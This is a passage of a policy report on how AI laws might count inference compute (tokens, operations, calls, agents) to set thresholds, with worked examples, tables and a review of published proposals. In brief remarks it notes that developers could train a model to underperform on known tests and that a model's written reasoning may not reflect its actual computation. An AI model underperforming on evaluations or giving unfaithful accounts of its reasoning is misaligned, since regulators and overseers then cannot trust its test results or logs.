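Most major providers charge for every reasoning token but show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so a customer can check only a small part of the total. *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that transparency alone cannot guarantee an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence.

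These studies address overcharging, but a regulatory trigger could give companies an incentive to underreport tokens. Requiring the same figure on the invoice and in the regulatory report would help, because a company that understated it would lose revenue. This wouldn't work for flat-rate subscriptions or for a laboratory's use of its own models, where nobody pays by the token.

The law would also have to specify which tokens count. Reasoning tokens take about as much computation as visible ones, but cached tokens take far less, and whether a token comes from the cache can depend on how soon one request follows another. OpenAI's standard cache lasts five to ten minutes without activity and an hour at most, although the company offers longer storage for newer models.

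At the fiftieth round of the coding job, the agent's conversation contains 125,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are new. If the agent's last software test took two minutes, the model can probably reuse its cached work on the other 122,500. If the test took 20 minutes, the standard cache would have expired and the model would have to process all 125,000, making the number of fresh tokens in that call 50 times as high. A rule that counted every token equally would give the same figure in both cases, but it would follow the actual computation less closely.

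Even total token counts are not fully comparable across models, because developers divide text into tokens differently. The same document can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

### Operations and secret model sizes

An outsider who knows only the number of tokens has to guess the number of operations, as with training data bought from a closed model. If a regulator knew only that a model had between 20 billion and 500 billion active parameters, its estimate for the coding job would range from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and it could not tell whether the job had crossed a threshold of 10¹⁹.

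Developers could give regulators the parameter count in confidence, which would remove most of this uncertainty, but the usage record would still omit some computation. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them, so the small model's work has to be added. Ansari considered including a mechanism to account for this work but dropped it because none of the four providers offered one and he found at most one academic source.

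Another approach is to count operations on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper published in April, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this. Engineers built them for debugging, so they offer little protection against tampering. The paper says secure metering still requires research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years before enough chips have it. A chip's total would also be hard to assign to a task, since providers often process many customers' requests together.

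### Where a task ends

A threshold per task needs a beginning and an end. They are clear enough when someone asks for one repair and the agent stops after making it. But an agent may instead watch over a company's software for months, fix faults as they appear and keep notes for later. Suppose it repairs four faults a day and uses 500,000 tokens on each:

| What counts as one task | Tokens per task | Above a threshold of 10 million? |
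|---|---|---|
| One repair | 500,000 | No |
| One day | 2 million | No |
| One week | 14 million | Yes |
| Thirty days | 60 million | Yes |

Treating each repair as a separate task seems natural if the faults are unrelated. If the repairs are all steps towards one large redesign, it is better to count the whole month's work as one task. The token record is the same in either case, so only someone who understands the work can decide how to count it.

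The provider may not be able to link the repairs to each other. If the agent keeps its notes in a file on the company's computer, each session can look like a new conversation to the provider. The company could attach a project number to its requests, but it would then decide where one project stopped and the next began. Old records may also be incomplete. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and it lets approved customers exclude their content from those logs. Billing totals may last longer, but they don't identify tasks.

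Measuring over a fixed period avoids these arguments, as in the rules on message rates in financial markets. A provider can easily add up one customer's tokens for a month, but the sum would measure the customer's total use, not the compute used for each task. An office of 5,000 people who each used 12,000 tokens in a month would reach the same 60 million as the agent, without anyone working on anything long or difficult.

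### Compute providers as record-keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, a formal role in regulation. These companies already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long. The paper describes record-keeping as highly feasible and says customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify this part of the data. Its account is based on privacy policies, other public information and conversations with providers.

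They call their method compute accounting. Its simplest form applies the hardware calculation used for training compute to everything a customer rents. For eight H100 chips rented for a day, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, this gives

8 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations.

The figure is an upper bound on the compute that any single task could have used on those chips that day. A better estimate would use measurements of chip activity, power or network traffic to account for idle time. But the bound equals the compute of about 70 of the coding jobs, and the invoice would be the same whether the chips ran 70 small tasks, one large task or a training run.

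Compute providers could learn more about how their hardware is used by classifying workloads. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on hardware data identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre, and that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Classification can distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference, but it cannot separate two customers' tasks, and providers cannot tell which model is running without access to the customer's code or data.

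Their proposal concerns companies that rent out hardware, and it leaves out services that sell access to a ready-made model. For a trigger on compute per task, a regulator would need both kinds of company, because each party sees a different part of the work:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The purpose of the task and every service used for it | Hidden reasoning, internal calls, model size |
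| Company running the scaffold | Agents, model calls, tool requests | The customer's work elsewhere, operations on a closed model |
| Model provider | Requests, tokens, its own model's size | Where the task ends, use of other providers |
| Compute provider | Chips, hours, power | Calls, tokens, tasks |

Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, as Google does when it trains its own models in its own data centres. Such a company could assemble a more complete record than separate companies, but an outsider would have fewer independent figures to compare. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a compute provider with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and suggest a whistleblower scheme.

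### Work spread over several providers

If a customer splits a job of 12 million tokens equally between three model providers, each records only 4 million. If the threshold for a duty is 10 million, none of the providers would know that the job had crossed it. Banks have the same problem when a customer splits cash payments between them.

Several companies can hold records of the same model's use. Anthropic's models are available directly and through Amazon and Google, and each platform has its own accounts and logs. For certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of the developer's practice.

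To add up the compute used for a task across companies, someone would have to match the customer's identity at each company, decide which requests belonged together and convert the tokens into a common unit. Heim and colleagues call for standard reports that regulators can combine across providers. They also suggest recording a customer's rate of use as well as their total use, because someone who trains a model in stages at different providers may stay below the threshold for total use at each one but still need a very large number of chips. The rate of use is a much weaker signal for inference, since a single task may need only a few chips and look like ordinary business use.

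### Private machines and open-weight models

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, the compute provider has an invoice for chip time, but no model company has a record of calls or tokens. If the hardware is privately owned, there is no invoice either, and only the owner has a log. Metering electricity would add little. Ansari notes in the hardware paper that power use alone can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

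Decentralised networks split a request between machines that belong to different people, so each owner may hold only part of the record. For open-weight models on private machines, Ansari sees no shared way to monitor use and relies instead on controls over the chips. A legal duty to report could still cover private users, but it would depend on their honesty. The duty would be easiest to enforce on customers of large commercial services, who may not be the users that most concern a regulator.

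### What joining the records would cost in privacy

A record of tokens and times reveals less than the text of a conversation, but records joined across providers could still show when a journalist began a long investigation, how hard a law firm was working on a case, or which weeks a company spent on a new product. Replacing names with codes would not prevent this, because the record is meant to link one person's activity over time. Someone may also have to read two requests to decide whether they belong to the same task.

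Heim and colleagues limit their scheme's intrusion on privacy by applying it to the few companies able to develop or deploy the most advanced systems. Data protection law also tends to restrict information about companies less than information about individuals. Neither point does much to resolve privacy concerns about a threshold on ordinary tasks, which individuals can reach for a few dollars. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement.

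To protect privacy, each provider could keep its own records and report only customers who cross the threshold. This works when the threshold applies to usage at a single provider. If it applies to a customer's total usage across several providers, someone has to combine the records of all customers, including those below the threshold, to find out who has crossed it.

Secure hardware might eventually reduce this conflict by letting a company prove one fact about a computation without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues say the technique still needs development and testing in commercial use. Ansari rates a version for inference as near-term, but none of the four providers offers it to customers who call their models. Combining records from different countries adds a legal problem, since the European Court of Justice has overturned two arrangements for transferring personal data from the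 EU to the United States.

### The five counts ranked

For models that people use through a cooperating provider, tokens are the most practical of the five counts:

| Rank | Count | How well a law could define it | How well an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens | Well for one model, if the law says how to treat cached tokens; less well across models | Against invoices, though hidden reasoning has to be taken on trust |
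| 2 | Operations (FLOP) | Very well, as a unit of arithmetic | Only with the model's size or access to hardware records |
| 3 | Model calls | Adequately, if the law fixes the boundary at the model | Against provider records, unless the calls are internal |
| 4 | Tool invocations | Poorly, because one invocation can start any amount of work | The request is visible to the provider, but often not what the tool does |
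| 5 | Agents | Very poorly, because a scaffold can divide the same loop in many ways | Mostly from the operator's own report |

Tokens rank above operations for now because providers already count them for every request and customers have a financial reason to dispute errors. Operations have the clearest definition and would rank first if developers had to disclose model sizes to the regulator. Calls appear in the same records as tokens, but the number of calls depends on where the boundary is drawn. In the earlier example, moving the boundary changed the count from 1 to 640 without changing the number of tokens.

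When open-weight models run on rented hardware, operations are the easiest of the five counts for an outsider to check, because the compute provider can calculate an upper bound from the chips and hours used. The other four counts exist only in the user's own logs. On privately owned machines, an outsider can't check any of the five without access to the hardware or its logs.

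## Proposals for triggers that take inference into account

Inference can be counted only after release and the count is hard to check, and the main published proposals do not use one to decide whom a law covers. Some keep training compute as the trigger and add to it. Others replace it with a measure of capability or features of the company. Proposals that include inference mostly use it as a condition for testing a model or as a reason to look at a particular run.

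### Training compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a training compute threshold as a filter. Crossing it would trigger closer examination, such as capability tests, and regulators would review the threshold at set intervals. To allow for improvements after training, the article suggests a safety buffer that sets the legal threshold below the level that worries the regulator. The buffer takes inference into account without requiring anyone to measure it. The article estimates that improvements after training are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, so a regulator concerned about models at 10²⁶ operations would set the threshold between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵.

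Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that such a filter cannot last. Compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even without a law. He contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks according to their capital, because companies generally want to grow but don't want a larger computing bill for the same result. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters.

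Ball sees two bad options for regulators. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, the law will cover only a few big companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it will cover much of the industry as chips get cheaper. He would rather adapt existing law and develop voluntary standards for testing.

A regulator would still face this dilemma at each periodic review, but either option does less damage if crossing the threshold leads only to a report and a test. Ball would accept reporting requirements for models at the frontier, so his disagreement with the filter's defenders is mostly about what should happen after a model crosses the threshold.

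Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on a longer essay by the company's head of research, Sara Hooker, questions whether the filter selects the right models. Thresholds for low birth weight in medicine and for obstacles near airports work because good evidence links the number directly to harm. Training compute is linked to risk only through capability, and the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both weak. Better data or a better design can raise capability without more compute, and risk also depends on where people use the model and what safety work went into it.

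Cohere's examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This compares the models' sizes, not their training compute, and a small model trained on more text can use more compute than its size suggests. Llama-3 8B is also newer, so the example is better evidence that thresholds go out of date than that compute is uninformative about models of the same age. Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting operations. As a developer, it has a commercial interest in where regulators set the thresholds.

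Neither critique supports counting inference instead. Ball's argument applies even more strongly to inference, because a developer pays for training once but for inference on every task. A company that halves its tokens per task saves money each day and also moves further below any threshold.

### A lower line for models trained to reason

Ord describes a two-part threshold that would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also cover models above a lower line, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had post-trained them so that heavy inference would be useful. He had earlier objected that adding inference to a threshold would regulate uses of a model rather than the model itself. The two-part version largely avoids that problem because it depends on what the developer did to the model before release.

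The table applies it to four open models, on the assumption that pre-training made up most of each total. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes from Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* (2026), which uses R1 as its main example of a model that matched OpenAI's o1 with little training compute.

| Model | Training operations | Trained to reason at length | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Covered by Ord's figures |
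|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |

Ord's two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. By the rule of thumb in the earlier version of his essay, a model at the lower threshold would need about 700 times the normal inference to match one at the upper threshold. MIRI reports that reasoning models performed on three science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with ten times as much compute. Based on that figure alone, the lower threshold could be 10²⁵.

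Ord himself objects that the second part adds complexity and blurs a clear boundary. Most leading developers now train their main models to reason at length, so the upper threshold would rarely matter and the law's threshold would in practice be 10²⁴. The relevant post-training would also be hard to define numerically. Ord notes that xAI's Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ operations for post-training without seeming to improve much, whereas the Tülu stage described earlier raised scores with 1/200,000 of that amount. A regulator could instead give the model ten times as many tokens and see whether its scores rise, but that would already be a test of capability.

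### Declared budgets, tests and logs

Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria, would leave the training threshold in place and add duties that concern inference. He proposes three technical annexes to the EU's code of practice:

- **Budget declaration.** The provider states the maximum reasoning budget per call that anyone can set in the deployed system. Signed interface specifications and logs would support the figure.
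- **Capability tests.** The provider runs its dangerous-capability tests at the highest inference budget it will offer.
- **Reasoning logs.** For high-risk applications, the provider keeps full records of the model's reasoning and shows them to auditors on request.

The first two proposals complement each other. *The Inference Gap* argues that a test at a fixed budget becomes outdated once the provider offers a larger one, and the experiments on token budgets support this. If the provider declared a maximum budget, outsiders could check whether the tests reached it. Signatories to the existing code already have a general duty to consider inference compute, but a stated number would be easier to check.

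The weak point of Caparelli Piochi's proposal is that it asks for a maximum per call, although he also warns that one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls. If a service allows 100,000 reasoning tokens per call and its agents make 400 calls on a task, that task can use 40 million reasoning tokens. A test of single calls at the declared maximum would miss nearly all of that. Declaring a maximum per task would fix this, but it would require a definition of a task.

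He says none of the three reforms needs a research breakthrough. That is plausible for declarations and tests but less so for logs, since he acknowledges that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that making it do so is an open research problem. A log would still record an agent's actions even if the reasoning in it were unfaithful, and that may be enough to reconstruct an incident. He limits budget declarations to services where the provider controls the infrastructure. For open-weight models he would rely on disclosure in the model's documentation, and distilled models would need a separate rule about their origins.

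### One task against all tasks

Caparelli Piochi writes that the aggregate inference compute of these agentic systems can far exceed the model's training budget. This is true of all tasks combined, but no ordinary single task uses that much compute.

Take his figure of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1. The coding job with four agents and 400 calls took 10¹⁹ operations at the uncorrected estimate, so training took 350,000 times as much. Making every call as long as possible doesn't close the gap. If each of the 400 calls processed a million tokens from scratch, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the total would be

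400 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Even with ten times that compute to allow for attention over such long texts, the task would use less than 1/4,000 as much compute as the training run. One task would have to process about 17.5 trillion tokens to match training.

A service running 10,000 coding jobs a day would use as much compute for inference in 35 days as was used to train the model, and about ten times as much in a year. Total inference compute reflects how much people use the service.

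A rule that simply added a task's compute to the model's training compute would almost never change the model's legal position, even when the extra inference greatly improved the result. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, the coding job would add about a millionth of the training total. The conversion that Pistillo and Villalobos propose avoids this problem, but it needs a different conversion rate for each kind of task.

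### Classifying models by what they can do

Another approach is to measure capability directly. According to Ansari's summary, Pacchiardi and colleagues would categorise general-purpose models under the AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains, without using compute as a proxy. Ord also raises the possibility of capability thresholds that assume a large inference budget, and thinks the AI Act allows them but California's SB 53 does not.

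The Act's wording supports him. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns compute. It also interprets Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high capabilities and to pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several problems with relying on capability tests. Test questions may have been in the training data, and small changes in a prompt can alter scores. Developers could train a model to do badly on a known test. Outsiders need much more access to verify a test result than a compute figure. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. The developer also learns the result only after paying for the training.

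Inference also complicates capability triggers, because a model's score depends on the inference budget used in the test. AISI's illustrative model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, assuming a logarithmic curve. Two laboratories that tested the model honestly, one with 10 million tokens and the other with 20 million, would put it in different legal classes. A capability trigger therefore needs a stated inference budget, which makes a token count part of the test.

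Regulators also have to decide which models to test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicts that the EU's compute threshold will matter more than its status as a presumption suggests, because the AI Office has too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model and the threshold gives it a definite place to start. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute and capability thresholds as having separate functions, so that neither can replace the other. On this view, regulators who want to measure capability have a reason to keep the compute threshold, since they need an easy way to choose which models to measure.

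### Regulating the company

A law could also attach duties to companies, an approach that Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan call entity-based regulation in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the approach as shifting attention from individual models or systems to the organisations that develop and deploy them. It reflects the view that an organisation's structure, incentives and culture shape how it handles risk. Duties could include internal reporting channels, safety committees or registration. For inference, Goemans and colleagues suggest a policy of extra review whenever a company deploys a model with extended reasoning.

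Regulating the company fits Ball's criticism of compute thresholds, since companies rarely shrink to escape a rule. It also covers AI that the company uses internally. Ord worries that developers could use inference to improve their best models without outsiders knowing, and he sees this as a reason to consider regulating the company. A covered laboratory running thousands of agents on its own research would have duties even if no one counted the agents. The law would still need a way to decide which companies it covers, such as California's revenue test.

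Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that company rules do little about open-weight models or work spread over many small organisations. Licensing could protect established companies from competitors, and internal procedures can become mere paperwork. A small firm that builds an unusually strong scaffold around a rented model might also fall below any size threshold. They reply that company rules should be a foundation, supplemented by more specific rules for powerful systems.

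### A constructed case for a fixed limit

None of these authors proposes a fixed number of calls, agents, tool invocations or operations per task that would trigger a legal duty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists inference thresholds only as a question for further research. Ansari includes rate limits among possible enforcement tools, but these restrict how fast a customer can use a system, not how large a task can be. The argument below is therefore this report's own.

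A law could apply only to models already classed as posing systemic risk. If a task used more than 30 million tokens, the operator would have to keep complete records, and a person would have to review the task before the agents acted again outside the operator's own computers. Limiting the rule to these models reduces the problem that weak models make the most calls. The 30-million-token threshold has some basis in evidence, because no model in AISI's tests completed the simulated attack on a corporate network with a smaller budget.

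Such a rule wouldn't require anyone to predict the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers will increasingly struggle to anticipate what others build around their models, so pre-release tests will miss some abilities. A token limit would apply to both familiar and unfamiliar scaffolds, and to the developer's internal projects. Because the duty is light, a false alarm would do much less harm than wrongly classifying a model as dangerous.

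The law could take its counting rule from research. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares agent systems under fixed budgets of 25 to 1,200 model calls. It counts every call by the controlling agent and its workers, including parallel calls. Under this rule, an operator could not lower its call count by giving the work to more agents.

Even this version has serious drawbacks. If an operator ran 10,000 tasks a day above the limit and each review took five minutes, it would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Most would be reading records of ordinary programming. The limit would also miss the long cyber tasks that Claude Mythos Preview solved with at most 2.5 million tokens. Automated screening could reduce the work, but the operator would then be using the limit to flag tasks for a closer look, and a limit used that way works better if the operator can change it without waiting for a new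 law.

### Three uses of a count

A count can decide who is regulated, set the budget at which someone must test a model, or alert an operator to review a run. The five tests for a good trigger give different results for each use:

| Test | Deciding who is regulated | Setting a test budget | Alerting an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Poorly, because better models often need fewer calls and tokens | The capability test measures risk more directly, so the count need not | Weakly, unless combined with another signal |
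| Can be measured and checked | Only with cooperating providers | Well, because the tester controls and records the run | Well for the operator, less well for outsiders |
| Known early enough | No, since use follows release | Yes, before the service offers the budget | Often, while the run is still going |
| Resists repackaging | Poorly | Fairly well, if tests include repeated and linked tasks | Partly, since users can divide work between accounts |
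| Keeps its meaning | Poorly, as models become more efficient | Only if the provider retests after changes | Only if the operator keeps adjusting it |

Goemans and colleagues discuss how cloud companies could treat a sudden rise in a customer's inference compute as an alert. Such a rise might reveal misuse that needs a lot of compute, such as searching software for weaknesses. They doubt that heavy inference use will remain unusual enough to stand out, so they suggest combining the alert with a classifier that looks for dangerous content. Companies would inspect specific records only if both signals appear and a verified customer's legitimate work doesn't explain them.

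Adding a second signal can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example with ten harmful jobs among ten million, a single threshold flagged about 11,000 jobs for each harmful one it found. Suppose a content classifier also flags 90% of harmful jobs and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first signal's. Flagging only the jobs that trigger both signals leaves about eight harmful jobs and 1,000 harmless ones, or roughly 120 flagged jobs per harmful one. In practice the errors would overlap, because a security company testing its own software would trigger both signals. Automated scanning of customers' content also raises privacy problems that a token count mostly avoids.

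### An agent service with a 50-million-token ceiling

An example of the testing use is a company that sells a coding agent and declares a ceiling of 50 million tokens per task. The repair job with four agents would just fit within that ceiling.

The declaration has to specify that the total includes every token that any agent reads or writes, including hidden reasoning and cached text. If a tool can call another model, those tokens count too. A token ceiling alone would leave gaps, so the company also lists the available tools and its other limits. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) offers a template for such a list in its "execution budget", which combines limits on context length, turns, tool calls, output tokens and time.

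The company's software keeps a running total and stops the task at 50 million. The systems in *Thinking Before Thinking* work similarly. Each tracks its remaining allowance and must submit whatever solution it has when the allowance runs out.

Before launch, the company runs dangerous-capability tests at the full 50 million tokens, with the same scaffold and tools that customers will use. It also reports results at smaller budgets so a regulator can see whether performance is still rising as the budget grows. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, the computing for a suite of 71 cyber tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,600. Staff, secure test environments and expert graders would cost far more, and biological risks would need different tests.

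Testing one attempt per task isn't enough, because a customer can submit the same task again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the customer can recognise a correct result, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Goemans and colleagues suggest basing tests on what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time. Someone with $10,000 could buy about 1,000 attempts at AISI's average cost, or up to 50 billion tokens. The ceiling limits each task but not that person's total use, so the company should test repeated attempts and tasks that continue from earlier notes.

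If the tests find a dangerous ability at 50 million tokens, lowering the ceiling may not remove it. A ceiling of 10 million tokens would reduce the success rate from 30% to about 17% on the logarithmic curve for AISI's illustrative model. The company might need to restrict tools, screen customers or delay the service instead.

If the company then wanted to raise the ceiling to 200 million, it would first have to repeat the tests at that level. Extending the same curve predicts about 41% success, but the prediction can't replace the test because models can level off or suddenly complete a task they couldn't before. A company that expects to grow could test at 200 million from the start and launch with a lower ceiling. The cost of testing would discourage it from declaring a ceiling far above what customers need.

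A change of model or scaffold also requires a retest, even if the ceiling stays the same. If a year of progress cuts the tokens needed by 60%, as on AISI's easier cyber tasks, the newer model would need only 50 million tokens for tasks that took the older one 125 million. A better scaffold can also have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Besides setting the ceiling, a law would have to specify which services have these duties. It could impose them on any agent service that uses a model already classed as posing systemic risk, but this would include many small companies with little expertise in testing. Alternatively, the model's developer could test common arrangements up to a stated budget and let its business customers rely on the results within that budget. A customer that wanted a higher ceiling, or had built a substantially different scaffold, would have to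 run its own tests or pay the developer to run them.
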